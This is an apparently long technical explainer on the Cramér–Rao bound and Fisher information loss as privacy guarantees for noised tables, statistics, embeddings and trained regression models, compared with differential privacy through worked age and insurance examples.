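# The Cramér–Rao Bound as a Privacy Guarantee for Noised Training Data and Model Statistics

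## Noised releases, the attacker, and two kinds of guarantee

The Cramér–Rao bound is a theorem in statistics that limits how accurately anyone can estimate an unknown quantity from random observations. Organisations often want to publish something derived from confidential data, such as a table of averages or a trained model, and add random noise first so that outsiders cannot work back to any one person. An outsider who tries anyway is estimating an unknown quantity, such as someone's age, from a noisy observation. Under certain conditions, the theorem therefore sets a minimum on the outsider's error.

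Farokhi and Sandberg applied this idea to household electricity meter readings in 2017. *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten, 2021) extended it to trained models. The established alternative is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change what the organisation publishes. Both approaches give a data holder a number to quote, but whether the data holder can rely on the Cramér–Rao number depends on who the attacker is, what they already know, and what counts as a successful attack.

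### Four kinds of release

The simplest case is a table of noised records. Suppose a data holder has a list of people's ages, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. A Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) approximates such a list well enough here, although it puts about 2% of people below age zero. The holder adds a random number to each age, drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 30, and publishes the results. A 52-year-old might appear in the published table as 88, 17, or even −4, but the noise mostly cancels in the average. For 10,000 people, the mean of the published ages is typically within about 0.3 years of the true mean.

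To release a noised statistic, the data holder keeps the records private and adds noise only to a summary of them, such as a mean or a count. The best-known example is the US census. Desfontaines (2026), in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, recounts that from 1990 to 2010 the Census Bureau relied mainly on swapping attributes between records, then realised that outsiders could rebuild individual records from the published tables. For 2020 it chose differentially private noise because this kept the numbers most useful among the options that blocked the attack. Since 4 June, the Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) has barred noise from the statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026),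 the Bureau will now coarsen data (grouping ages into ranges, for instance) or withhold it, and products it has already published are unaffected. The order does not apply to companies, hospitals or other data holders.

Holders often publish such statistics more than once. Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied repeated noised averages taken with and without a target person in *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates*. They found that when the background group stays fixed, all the copies reduce to a single contrast between the target and everyone else, and extra copies help the attacker only by averaging out the noise.

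A gradient is also a statistic. It lists the small adjustments to a model's parameters that would reduce the model's error on some piece of data. When many devices train one model together, they send gradients to a server and keep their raw data. *Modulated learning for private and distributed regression with just a single sample* (2026) studies an extreme case, in which each device holds one record and sends one randomised, gradient-like vector.

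The holder can also train a model as usual and add noise to the finished parameters. Hannun and colleagues did this with linear and logistic regression, two standard methods that fit a weight to each input variable. They added Gaussian noise to each of the best-fitting weights and released the result. Each weight depends on all the training records, so nobody's age appears in the release, but each person's record has still shifted the weights slightly.

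The remaining kind is the noised embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text or image so that similar inputs get similar lists. Search systems store embeddings in place of documents. The usual way to protect them, which *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) credits to Morris and colleagues, is to add scaled Gaussian noise to each one. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats the same construction more generally, for any encoder whose output someone else will process. Each input has its own embedding, so a noised embedding resembles a noised record more than a noised average.

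Embeddings also show why a theorem is useful here, since noise that defeats known attacks may not stop a new one. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each coordinate made earlier methods for turning embeddings back into text much less effective. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, then built an attack that removes the noise before reconstructing the text. It beat the earlier method by about 154% on BLEU, a score of word overlap with the original.

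### What the attacker knows and wants

The attacker sees the release, and most of the literature deliberately assumes that they know much more. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) defines an informed adversary as one who knows the training algorithm, the released model's parameters, every training record except the target's, and perhaps something about the target. Hardly anyone knows this much, but Balle and colleagues argue that a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against weaker ones. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) goes further and lets the attacker control the other records, which can happen when a crowd of volunteers supplies the data.

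Assuming an informed adversary also makes the different kinds of release comparable. Suppose the holder publishes the mean age of 1,000 people with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.03. The adversary can multiply the published mean by 1,000 and subtract the 999 ages they already know. This leaves the target's age plus noise of standard deviation 30, as in the table of noised records.

We can also assume that attackers know how much noise the holder added, though not the particular random draws. Keeping the amount secret would not help much. Wang and colleagues calculate that an attacker who can submit the same text ten times to a service that returns 768-number embeddings can estimate the noise level to within about 0.85%.

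Attackers have different aims. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and wants a missing piece, such as an income or a diagnosis. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith, 2012) considers a curator who publishes statistics relating a yes-or-no condition, such as a disease, to attributes the attacker already has, such as postcode, age and gender. If the curator publishes enough of these statistics, each with noise much smaller than 1/√n for n people, the attacker can recover the condition for almost everyone. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover a whole record, such as a photograph from a model's training set.

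A membership inference attack tries only to determine whether a person's record is in the data. That fact can be sensitive, since presence in a clinic's dataset may reveal that someone sought treatment. Often, though, the sensitive information is in the record's contents. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer et al., 2022) gives the example of a mobile phone, whose location is sensitive but whose presence on the network is not.

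An informed adversary who can reconstruct a record accurately can also tell which of two candidate records was in the data, by checking which is closer to the reconstruction. So a release that prevents membership inference also prevents accurate reconstruction. The converse does not hold. Balle and colleagues found that settings far too weak to hide membership could still stop their reconstruction attacks, which is much of the reason to measure reconstruction error directly.

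### Scoring a guess

An estimator is any rule that turns a release into a guess. For the age table, one estimator returns the published age, so its guess for someone published as 88 is 88. Another ignores the release and always returns 40.

To judge a rule, fix one person and imagine the holder drawing the noise over and over. The rule's bias is the gap between its average guess and the truth. Its variance is the average squared distance of its guesses from their own average. The mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between guess and truth, combines the two:

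$$\text{MSE} = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2.$$

If the attacker uses the released number as the estimate, the bias is zero, because the noise averages to zero, and the variance is 30² = 900. The MSE is therefore 900 for every person, and the typical error is 30 years. A rule with zero bias at every possible true value is called an unbiased estimator. If the attacker always answers 40, the variance is zero and the bias depends on the person's age. The MSE is then 100 for a 50-year-old and 3,025 for a 95-year-old. For anyone between 10 and 70 years old, always answering 40 gives a lower MSE than using the released number.

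It does so by using a prior, which is whatever the attacker believes before seeing the release. Here the prior is that ages centre on 40 with a standard deviation of 20, which anyone could find in public tables. Priors also matter for scoring attacks. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, an attacker who says "healthy" every time is right 99.99% of the time without learning anything from the release. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports an attack's success minus the baseline success available without the release.

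For records with many numbers, such as images, researchers usually average the squared error over the d coordinates. MSE is convenient but measures harm imperfectly. Balle and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, where an attack that gets the background wrong but the licence plate right has a high MSE and still breaches privacy.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) involves no guess and no error. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and feed each to the same randomised procedure M, which might publish a noised mean or train a model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

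$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

With δ = 0, ε caps the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1, no output can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with one dataset as with the other. The cap is 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Guo and colleagues note that an attacker who starts from even odds can guess membership correctly at most about 53% of the time when ε = 0.1, and up to 88% when ε = 2.

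The δ allows for outputs that break the cap. Gaussian noise requires it because an output far enough into the tails can be arbitrarily more likely under one dataset than under its neighbour, so no finite ε covers every output. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out that the same pair (ε, δ) can describe protection that weakens gradually on rare occasions or a complete disclosure of the secret with probability δ. The standard advice is to keep δ well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

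Mironov's own proposal, Rényi differential privacy (RDP), limits an average of the probability ratio where ordinary DP limits the maximum. If P and Q are the output distributions on two neighbouring datasets, the Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{\ln \int p(x)^{\alpha}\,q(x)^{1-\alpha}\,dx}{\alpha-1},$$

where p and q are the probability densities of P and Q. The integral is the average, over outputs drawn from Q, of the ratio p/q raised to the power α. A procedure is (α, ε)-RDP if the divergence never exceeds ε for any neighbouring pair. A larger α gives more weight to extreme ratios, and letting α go to infinity recovers DP with δ = 0. An (α, ε)-RDP procedure is also (ε + log(1/δ)/(α−1), δ)-DP for any δ between 0 and 1. The practical attraction is that when a holder makes several releases from the same data, their RDP costs at a given α simply add up.

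That property suits model training, which uses the data thousands of times. DP-SGD, the method of Abadi and colleagues, modifies stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network in many small steps. At each step the algorithm draws a random group of examples, computes a separate gradient for each, and shrinks any gradient longer than a set length C, which limits the influence of any single example. It then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and moves the parameters by the noisy average. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, describes this kind of gradient noise as the most common way to make such models differentially private. A tighter bound on the total privacy loss can give a much smaller ε. For 10,000 steps that each use 1% of the data, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and a noise multiplier of 4, Abadi and colleagues' accounting gives ε ≈ 1.26, while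 an earlier theorem gives 9.34 for the same training.

### One table of ages, two guarantees

For the noised ages, the Cramér–Rao bound implies that any unbiased estimator has a mean squared error of at least 900, or a root-mean-square error of at least 30 years. That sounds like strong protection in a population whose ages vary by 20 years.

DP compares every pair of ages the person might have, for every number the holder might publish. Suppose the published number is 110. A person aged 80 is about 55 times as likely to produce it as a person aged 20, and the ratio grows for larger numbers. About one 80-year-old in six gets a published value of 110 or more. The attacker's average error is large, and an attacker who sees such a value still cannot pin down the age, but can come close to ruling out that the person is 20.

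The difficulty of interpreting ε is a reason not to conclude that DP is right and the error bound wrong. Kulynych and colleagues examine the 2020 census state-level data, which satisfy DP with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard analysis, the release could raise an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute by more than 99 percentage points. Their tighter analysis lowers the worst case to 52 points, and for a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 it is less than 0.001 points. A data holder who knows only that ε is 10.6 could reasonably be alarmed or relaxed. An error floor of 30 years can be understood directly, and Hannun and colleagues can compute their floor for a particular record or attribute, whereas DP gives a single worst-case figure.

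The guarantee's weak point is that it assumes an unbiased attacker. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) notes that the practical Cramér–Rao bounds on reconstruction leave out attackers who use a prior. Maeng and colleagues observe that most real attacks use one, either explicitly or through a neural network trained on similar data.

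## How the Cramér–Rao bound limits an estimate made from noised data

A derivation of a few lines gives the 30-year floor for the noised ages. It shows where the attacker is assumed to be unbiased and what else must hold before a data holder can quote the number.

In the table of ages, the private value θ is a person's true age, and the release y is the number the holder publishes for them. The attacker knows how the holder draws the noise, and therefore knows p(y | θ), the probability density of each possible y, for every candidate age θ.

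### The score and Fisher information

Suppose y is 88. If the attacker raises the candidate age slightly, 88 becomes slightly more probable. The score is the rate of that change, as a fraction of the probability itself:

$$s(y,\theta)=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(y\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{p(y\mid\theta)}\,\frac{\partial p(y\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta}.$$

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, log p is −(y − θ)²/2σ² plus a constant, so the score is (y − θ)/σ². With σ = 30, a candidate age of 52 and a published value of 88, the score is 36/900 = 0.04, which means a 53-year-old is about 4% more likely than a 52-year-old to appear in the table as 88. If the published value were 17, the score would be −0.039, and a 53-year-old would be about 4% less likely than a 52-year-old to appear as 17.

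Over many draws of the noise, the positive and negative scores cancel. For every θ the density integrates to one, so its total cannot change as θ moves:

$$E[s]=\int \frac{\partial p(y\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta}\,dy=\frac{d}{d\theta}\int p(y\mid\theta)\,dy=0.$$

To measure how informative the release is, we therefore square the score before averaging. The result is the Fisher information:

$$I(\theta)=E\big[s(y,\theta)^2\big].$$

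For Gaussian noise, the Fisher information is E[(y − θ)²]/σ⁴ = σ²/σ⁴ = 1/σ², which is 1/900 for the age table. Some papers, including one by Hannun and colleagues, instead define Fisher information as minus the average second derivative of log p, which gives the same value for smooth densities like the Gaussian.

### From information to a floor

Let g(y) be the attacker's guess. If g is unbiased, its average equals θ whatever θ is:

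$$\int g(y)\,p(y\mid\theta)\,dy=\theta .$$

Now differentiate both sides with respect to θ. The right side gives 1. On the left, the derivative of p equals s times p, so the equation becomes E[g·s] = 1. The average score is zero, so we can subtract θ from g without changing anything:

$$E\big[(g-\theta)\,s\big]=1 .$$

An unbiased guess has to rise on the occasions when y favours a higher age, and this equation fixes by how much. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of an average product is never more than the product of the two average squares. Applied here, it gives

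$$1\le E\big[(g-\theta)^2\big]\cdot E\big[s^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(g)\,I(\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \operatorname{Var}(g)\ge\frac{1}{I(\theta)} .$$

For the age table, the Cramér–Rao bound means that no unbiased estimate can have a standard error below 30 years. An attacker who simply repeats the published number has a standard error of exactly 30 years, so no other unbiased method can do better.

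One of the derivation's two conditions is regularity, which allows us to move the derivative inside the integral. This condition can fail when the noise density drops abruptly to zero. Suppose the holder adds noise spread evenly between −30 and +30 years. Inside that range the density is flat, so the score is zero, and the formula gives zero information and an infinite floor. Yet someone whose published age is 70 must be between 40 and 100, and the published number is typically off by only 17 years. The formula leaves this out because all the information about θ comes from the edges of the range, which move with θ. *Ensuring Privacy with Constrained Additive Noise by Minimizing Fisher Information* (Farokhi and Sandberg, 2018) therefore requires the noise density to fall to zero at the ends of its range. A holder who uses evenly spread noise should not quote a Cramér–Rao floor.

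The bound 1/I(θ) also assumes that the attacker's estimate is unbiased. If their average guess is ψ(θ) instead of θ, the bound on the variance becomes ψ′(θ)²/I(θ). An attacker who always answers 40 has ψ′(θ) = 0, so the bound is zero.

### Laplace noise

The Laplace distribution is the standard noise for differential privacy with δ = 0. Its density is e^(−|w|/b)/2b, where b sets the width, so it has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The score is 1/b when y is above θ and −1/b when y is below. Its square is always 1/b², so the Fisher information is 1/b² and the standard deviation of an unbiased estimate is at least b. The bound holds despite the kink at the peak because the density is continuous there.

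Laplace noise with scale b has a variance of 2b². To match the Gaussian's standard deviation of 30 years, the holder needs b ≈ 21.2, which lowers the floor to 21.2 years. An unbiased attacker can't get that close from a single release, because the only unbiased estimate from one noised age is the published number, which has a standard error of 30 years. The floor is still correct, but it is looser than it is for Gaussian noise.

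### Releasing a statistic

Now suppose the holder publishes only the mean age of 1,000 people, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 years. The attacker is an informed adversary who knows the other 999 ages. If the target were one year older, the mean would rise by 1/1,000 of a year. The score with respect to the target's age is therefore 1/1,000 of the score with respect to the mean, and

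$$I=\frac{(1/1000)^2}{0.1^2}=10^{-4},\qquad \text{floor}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{I}}=100\text{ years}.$$

In general, the floor for a mean of n people is nσ, so a little noise can protect individuals in a large group while keeping the mean useful. If ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, the mean of 1,000 randomly chosen people already differs from the population's mean by about 0.6 years, so noise of 0.1 years adds little error. That noise gives a floor of 100 years for a mean of 1,000 people, but only two years for a mean of 20.

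No human age is uncertain by 100 years, so we should not take that figure literally. An unbiased attacker would often have to guess negative ages, and an attacker who ruled out implausible ages would do better. A floor far beyond the plausible range means that the release adds almost nothing to what the attacker could already guess.

For a mean, the floor is the same for everyone, but this is not true of every statistic. Farokhi and Sandberg also consider a published variance, which responds strongly to extreme values. Among 1,000 people with a mean age of 40, the variance changes with the age x of one person at a rate of about 2(x − 40)/1,000 per year. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the variance (about 400), the floor is about 9 years for a 95-year-old and 50 years for a 50-year-old. For a 40-year-old, the rate is zero, so the floor is infinite.

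The Cramér–Rao bound is infinite at 40, but the release can still reveal something about the target's age, because Fisher information only measures the effect of small changes around the true value. Replacing the 40-year-old with a 95-year-old would raise the variance by about 3, which is three standard deviations of the noise. An informed adversary could therefore nearly rule out that the target is 95.

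### Several private values at once

A record usually holds many numbers, and a release may depend on many records. Write the private values as a vector z. The score becomes a vector with one entry for each private value, and the Fisher information becomes a matrix, I = E[s sᵀ]. For any unbiased estimate ẑ, the bound is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat z)\succeq I^{-1},$$

where the symbol means that the left side minus the right side has no negative eigenvalues. In practice this gives a floor for every private value, and for every weighted combination of them. The variance of the estimate of the i-th value is at least the i-th diagonal entry of I⁻¹.

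The proof is the same as for a single value. Because ẑ is unbiased, E[(ẑ − z)sᵀ] is the identity matrix. For any two vectors u and v, Cauchy–Schwarz then gives (uᵀv)² ≤ (uᵀCov(ẑ)u)(vᵀI v), where I is the Fisher information matrix. Setting v = I⁻¹u gives uᵀCov(ẑ)u ≥ uᵀI⁻¹u, a lower bound on the variance of the weighted combination uᵀẑ.

Gaussian noise makes the matrix easy to compute. Suppose the holder publishes f(z), a list of statistics or model parameters, and adds independent noise of standard deviation σ to each. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of how much each released number changes per unit change in each private value. The score is Jᵀ(y − f(z))/σ², and averaging its products gives

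$$I=\frac{J^{\mathsf T}J}{\sigma^2}.$$

The formula depends on the data only through J, so the holder needs only the sensitivity of the release and the size of the noise to compute it. Hannun and colleagues apply it to trained models, where f is the whole training procedure.

For the mean of 1,000 ages, J is a single row with 1/1,000 in every position. The matrix JᵀJ has a million identical entries and no inverse, which corresponds to the fact that nobody can recover 1,000 unknown ages from one number. Farokhi and Sandberg point out that when a release contains fewer numbers than there are unknowns, there may be no unbiased estimator for the bound to restrict.

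They avoid this by assuming the worst about what the attacker knows. If everyone else in the database colludes with the attacker, only one value remains unknown, and its floor is the inverse of a single diagonal entry of I. Farokhi and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018) use the same argument in *Security versus Privacy* for an eavesdropper who knows every entry except one. Both papers then replace the largest diagonal entry with the trace, the sum of all the diagonal entries, because it is easier to optimise. The trace still gives a valid floor, but a very low one when the database contains many people. For the 1,000 ages it gives about 3 years, while the true floor for this attacker is 100 years.

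Knowing the other records can lower the floor but never raise it. Suppose a holder publishes a couple's combined income and, separately, one partner's income, each with independent Gaussian noise of $5,000. An attacker who knows neither income estimates the other partner's by subtraction. The result contains both noise terms, so the floor is about $7,100. An attacker who already knows the first partner's income needs only the combined figure, and the floor is $5,000. Hannun and colleagues prove in general that the diagonal block of I⁻¹ for one record is never smaller than the inverse of that record's own block of I. A data holder can therefore do the simpler calculation for an informed attacker, and the resulting floor also holds against unbiased attackers who know less.

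### Repeated releases and later processing

When a holder publishes twice with independent noise, the two probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add and so do the scores. The cross term in the squared score averages to zero, which leaves

$$I_{1,2}(\theta)=I_1(\theta)+I_2(\theta).$$

If the holder publishes m independently noised copies of the same value, the information is m/σ² and the floor is σ/√m. Nine copies of the noised age reduce the floor from 30 years to 10, and 900 copies reduce it to one year. A holder who draws the noise once and republishes the same noised value reveals nothing more after the first release.

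An attacker who has many noised copies can also get close to the floor for Laplace noise. With 100 copies at a standard deviation of 30 years, the floor is 2.1 years. The average of the copies is off by 3 years, but their median is off by about 2.3.

In a traffic-monitoring example, Farokhi and Sandberg looked for the best noise to add to a series of reports. A car leaves its owner's house and reports its position at regular intervals, and the location of the house is private. Independent noise on each report would average out, so they draw one false starting point and one false speed, and report the journey a car would have made with them. All the reports are then consistent with the same wrong house, but the reported position drifts away from the real one. To keep the driver's protection constant, the total squared error over the journey has to grow with the cube of the number of reports.

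Processing the published table cannot increase the information it contains about the true ages, provided the processing does not use the true ages again. For example, the holder or anyone else might round the published ages or replace negative ones with zero. Any guess computed from the processed table could also be computed from the published table, so the original bound still applies. Differential privacy has the same property, which matters because a holder cannot control what others do with a release.

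The bound is harder to apply when records are related. Hannun and colleagues say that their measure, unlike differential privacy, does not implicitly degrade when the data are correlated, because the matrix limits combinations of entries as well as single ones. That is right for an attacker who treats every entry as free to take any value. But suppose the age table includes a pair of twins and the attacker knows it. Their two published ages are then two noised copies of one number, and averaging them gives an error of 21 years, well under the 30-year floor. This does not contradict the bound, because the average would be a biased estimate for two people of different ages. Farokhi and Sandberg are more careful, and say that correlations in a database can break both their method and differential privacy. Anyone relying on the bound has to count linked records as one.

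### From survey interviews to smart meters

*On Randomized Response Surveys of Binary Characteristics Using Polychotomous Response Variables* (Nayak and Adeshiyan, 2007) describes a method Warner introduced in 1965 that adds noise to protect people answering surveys on embarrassing subjects. Each person draws one of two questions, "Do you belong to group A?" or "Do you belong to the rest?", and answers it truthfully. The interviewer hears only yes or no, without knowing which question was drawn.

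Suppose 10% of people evade tax and three-quarters of respondents draw the direct question. Then 30% answer yes, and the interviewer can work back from 30% to 10%. Someone who answers yes has a 25% chance of being an evader. The estimate is less accurate than one from honest answers to a direct question. With 1,000 respondents, the typical error in the estimated share is about 2.9 percentage points, against 0.9 for the direct question. *Simple randomized response procedures with bounded respondent risk for quantitative data* (Albers, 1982) describes a 1971 proposal by Warner for numerical answers, in which each person adds a random number to the true answer, as in the table of noised ages.

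Survey designers then had to compare methods on privacy as well as accuracy. Albers lists several people who said so in the 1970s, including Anderson (1977) in *Efficiency versus protection in a general randomized response model*. Hannun and colleagues cite this paper as an early study of the loss of Fisher information, and Farokhi and Sandberg cite it as an early use of Fisher information to measure privacy.

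Bose (2014) reports in *Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* that Anderson studied how much information randomised answers provide, but judged privacy by how uncertain the true value remains, on average, once someone has seen the answer. Unlike the Cramér–Rao bound, that measure depends on how the true values vary across the population. Nayak and Adeshiyan use Fisher information to measure what an answer reveals about the share of people in group A. More of that information is better in a survey, because the survey's purpose is to estimate that share. Farokhi and Sandberg apply the bound to the individual's own value, where more information is worse for privacy.

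Survey statisticians also anticipated the rival guarantee, differential privacy, more than twenty years before it had that name. Albers requires that no answer be more than R times as likely from a person with one true value as from a person with another, and suggests values of R between 2 and 10. For a single person's answer, this is differential privacy with δ = 0 and ε between 0.7 and 2.3.

Farokhi and Sandberg (2017) studied smart meters, whose readings can show when people are at home and what they are doing, which could interest burglars, advertisers or governments. A household battery can disguise this by charging and discharging when its owner chooses, so the meter records true consumption plus the battery's contribution. The battery acts as a source of noise, but its limited capacity rules out Gaussian and Laplace noise, which can take any value.

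### The noise with the least Fisher information

Farokhi and Sandberg therefore asked which noise, confined to a range from −a to a, has the least Fisher information and so the highest floor. Writing the noise density as u(w)² turns the Fisher information into four times the integral of u′(w)². The function u must be zero at both ends, and its square must integrate to one. The smoothest such function is half a wave of a cosine, and squaring it gives the density

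$$\gamma(w)=\frac{1}{a}\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi w}{2a}\right),\qquad -a\le w\le a .$$

When noise is limited to between −a and a, the density with the least Fisher information is a squared cosine. Its Fisher information is π²/a², so the standard deviation of an unbiased estimate is at least a/π. With noise of at most 30 years either way, an unbiased attacker's typical error is at least 9.5 years. The same density is best for any single released number, whether it is a weighted average or a variance. Farokhi (2019), in *Taking a Lesson from Quantum Particles for Statistical Data Privacy*, notes that u, the square root of the density, satisfies Schrödinger's equation, and that the cosine is the lowest energy state of a particle trapped in a box.

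Without a limit on the noise's range, no noise minimizes Fisher information, because adding more always reduces it. In that case Farokhi and Sandberg limit the variance instead, and the best noise is Gaussian. Farokhi states the trade-off as a rule that Fisher information times noise variance is at least 1. For a single noised value, this follows from the Cramér–Rao bound, because the published value is an unbiased estimate whose error is the noise. The bound therefore can't exceed the variance of the noise the holder added.

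Besides reducing accuracy, noise that hides individuals also makes tampering harder to detect. Farokhi and Mohajerin Esfahani consider someone who intercepts a release and shifts it slightly before users see it. They show that the ease of detecting a small shift is proportional to the Fisher information. For a single released number, the product of their privacy and security measures is constant, whatever the shape of the noise.

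The table compares three kinds of noise added to one person's age, all with a standard deviation of 30 years. The last column gives the largest factor by which the probability of publishing the same number can differ between two ages from 0 to 100. Differential privacy with δ = 0 limits this factor.

| Noise | Range | Floor for an unbiased attacker | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Unlimited | 30 years | Unlimited |
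| Cosine-squared | −83 to 83 years | 26.4 years | Unlimited |
| Laplace | Unlimited | 21.2 years | About 110 (ε ≈ 4.7) |

Only the noise with the lowest floor meets the strict form of differential privacy. Cosine-squared noise shows most clearly that a high floor does not ensure this form of privacy. The noise never exceeds 83 years, so if the published age is 120, the person must be at least 37. An attacker can rule out every younger age, even though the floor is over 26 years.

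Farokhi and Sandberg find that, for a weighted average, Gaussian noise has half the Fisher information of Laplace noise with the same variance. They describe the Cramér–Rao guarantee as weaker than differential privacy, both in what it requires and in what it promises, but say in its favour that a lower bound on error has a clear meaning. Their Gaussian noise also satisfies the looser (ε, δ) form of differential privacy when its variance is large enough.

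*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for a single release with δ = 0, the best noise for differential privacy has a staircase-shaped density. As the number of releases grows and each person's influence on them shrinks, the best noise for differential privacy becomes the noise that minimises Fisher information, which is again Gaussian if the data holder measures accuracy by squared error.

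## Measuring what a trained model leaks about each record

A trained model is a statistic, like a mean or a variance, but no simple formula gives the weights of a logistic regression from its training records. This makes it harder to tell how far the weights move when one person's age changes. Hannun and colleagues showed in 2021 how to calculate this. They treat the released weights as a noisy observation of the training data, compute the Fisher information matrix of that observation, and reduce it to one number, the Fisher information loss (FIL), written η.

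The square of η is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. With Gaussian noise on the weights, the matrix is again JᵀJ/σ², where J is now the Jacobian of the weights, so

$$\eta=\frac{\lVert J\rVert_2}{\sigma},$$

where ‖J‖₂ is the furthest the weights can move, per unit of change, when the data change slightly. A small η means good protection, because no unbiased estimate of a private value can have a standard error below 1/η.

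### How one record moves the weights

Training a linear or logistic model means finding the weights w* that minimise a total loss,

$$w^*=\arg\min_w\;\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(w^{\mathsf T}x_j,\,y_j)+\frac{n\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Here x_j is the list of inputs for person j, y_j is the outcome to predict, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. The last term is regularisation, which keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength.

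At the minimum, the slope of the total loss with respect to every weight is zero. A small change to person i's record alters the slope of that person's own term, so the total slope is no longer zero and the weights have to move until it is. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss with respect to the weights. If the loss curves steeply, a small movement is enough. Differentiating the zero-slope condition gives

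$$J_i=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_{x,y}\nabla_w\,\ell(w^{*\mathsf T}x_i,\,y_i).$$

The second factor is the mixed derivative of the loss, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the person's record. For linear regression with squared-error loss, this derivative is xwᵀ + (wᵀx − y)I for the inputs, where I is the identity matrix, and −x for the outcome. Here H is the sum of xxᵀ over all records plus nλI. For logistic regression, which predicts a probability s, the mixed derivative for the inputs is s(1 − s)xwᵀ + (s − y)I. H is the same for everyone, so once the holder has inverted it, finding each person's η takes little computation.

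Suppose a health insurer fits a line that predicts yearly medical costs from age. To keep the model to one weight, we measure ages from their average of 40 and costs from their average. The insurer has 1,000 customers whose ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, and the fitted weight is $50 per year of age, so the model predicts that a 50-year-old costs $500 more than average. With no regularisation, H is the sum of the squared ages, or 400,000. The insurer adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 cents to the weight and publishes it. If individual costs typically differ from the line by $2,000, the weight would vary by about $3 from one sample of 1,000 people to the next, so the noise barely affects the model's accuracy.

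For a customer with age x and cost y, the weight changes by (y − 2wx)/H per year of age and by x/H per dollar of cost. Dividing the noise level by the size of each rate gives the floors for age and cost.

| Customer | Cost relative to average | Floor for age | Floor for cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50, costs as predicted | +$500 | 80 years | $4,000 |
| Aged 50, costs $3,000 above prediction | +$3,500 | 16 years | $4,000 |
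| Aged 95, costs as predicted | +$2,750 | 14.5 years | $727 |

The same release protects these three people very differently. Someone can be exposed because the model predicts them badly or because they are far from the average, like the 95-year-old. A 50-year-old whose costs are $1,000 above average has an infinite floor for age because y − 2wx is zero. The bound has the same blind spot for a 40-year-old when a variance is published.

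### One attribute, one person or everyone

The full matrix has a row and a column for every number in the training data. To get the FIL for one person, the holder takes the block of rows and columns belonging to that person's record. For one attribute of one person, the block is a single diagonal entry. For one attribute across the whole dataset, it contains the entries whose row and column both belong to that attribute. Each block gives the Cramér–Rao bound for an informed adversary, who knows all the training data outside that block.

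A single attribute's η is easy to interpret because 1/η is in the attribute's own units. For a whole record, η depends on the units the holder chose. The 50-year-old with typical costs has an η of about 0.0125 if the insurer records costs in dollars and about 0.25 if it records them in thousands of dollars. The floor of 1/η is correct in both cases, but in the second it comes from the cost and gives almost no information about the age. A holder who wants to quote one η per person therefore has to put the attributes on comparable scales first.

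Hannun and colleagues trained linear and logistic models to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST (12,665 training images) and planes from cars in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (10,000 images). Before training, they scaled each set so that no image had a length above one, then reduced every image to 20 numbers. They report η for noise with a standard deviation of 1, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 makes η ten times as large.

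On MNIST, the values of η fall into two clusters, with 0s leaking more than 1s. On CIFAR-10 the clusters overlap, but cars leak more than planes on average. The images with the smallest η are plainly written 1s and small planes against blue sky, while those with the largest η are unusual examples of their class. Which images leak most also depends on the model. Of the 100 MNIST images that leak most from the linear model, only 24 are among the top 100 for the logistic model, and for CIFAR-10 the overlap is 34.

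Looking for records that the model predicts badly, instead of computing the matrix, can miss records that the model leaks a lot about. When Hannun and colleagues tested 2,000 MNIST images, those with a low η always had a low loss, but those with a high η turned up at every level of loss, including the lowest. Similarly, the 95-year-old in the insurer's data has a prediction error of zero and the lowest floor for age in the table.

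### Guessing a gene variant and a marital status

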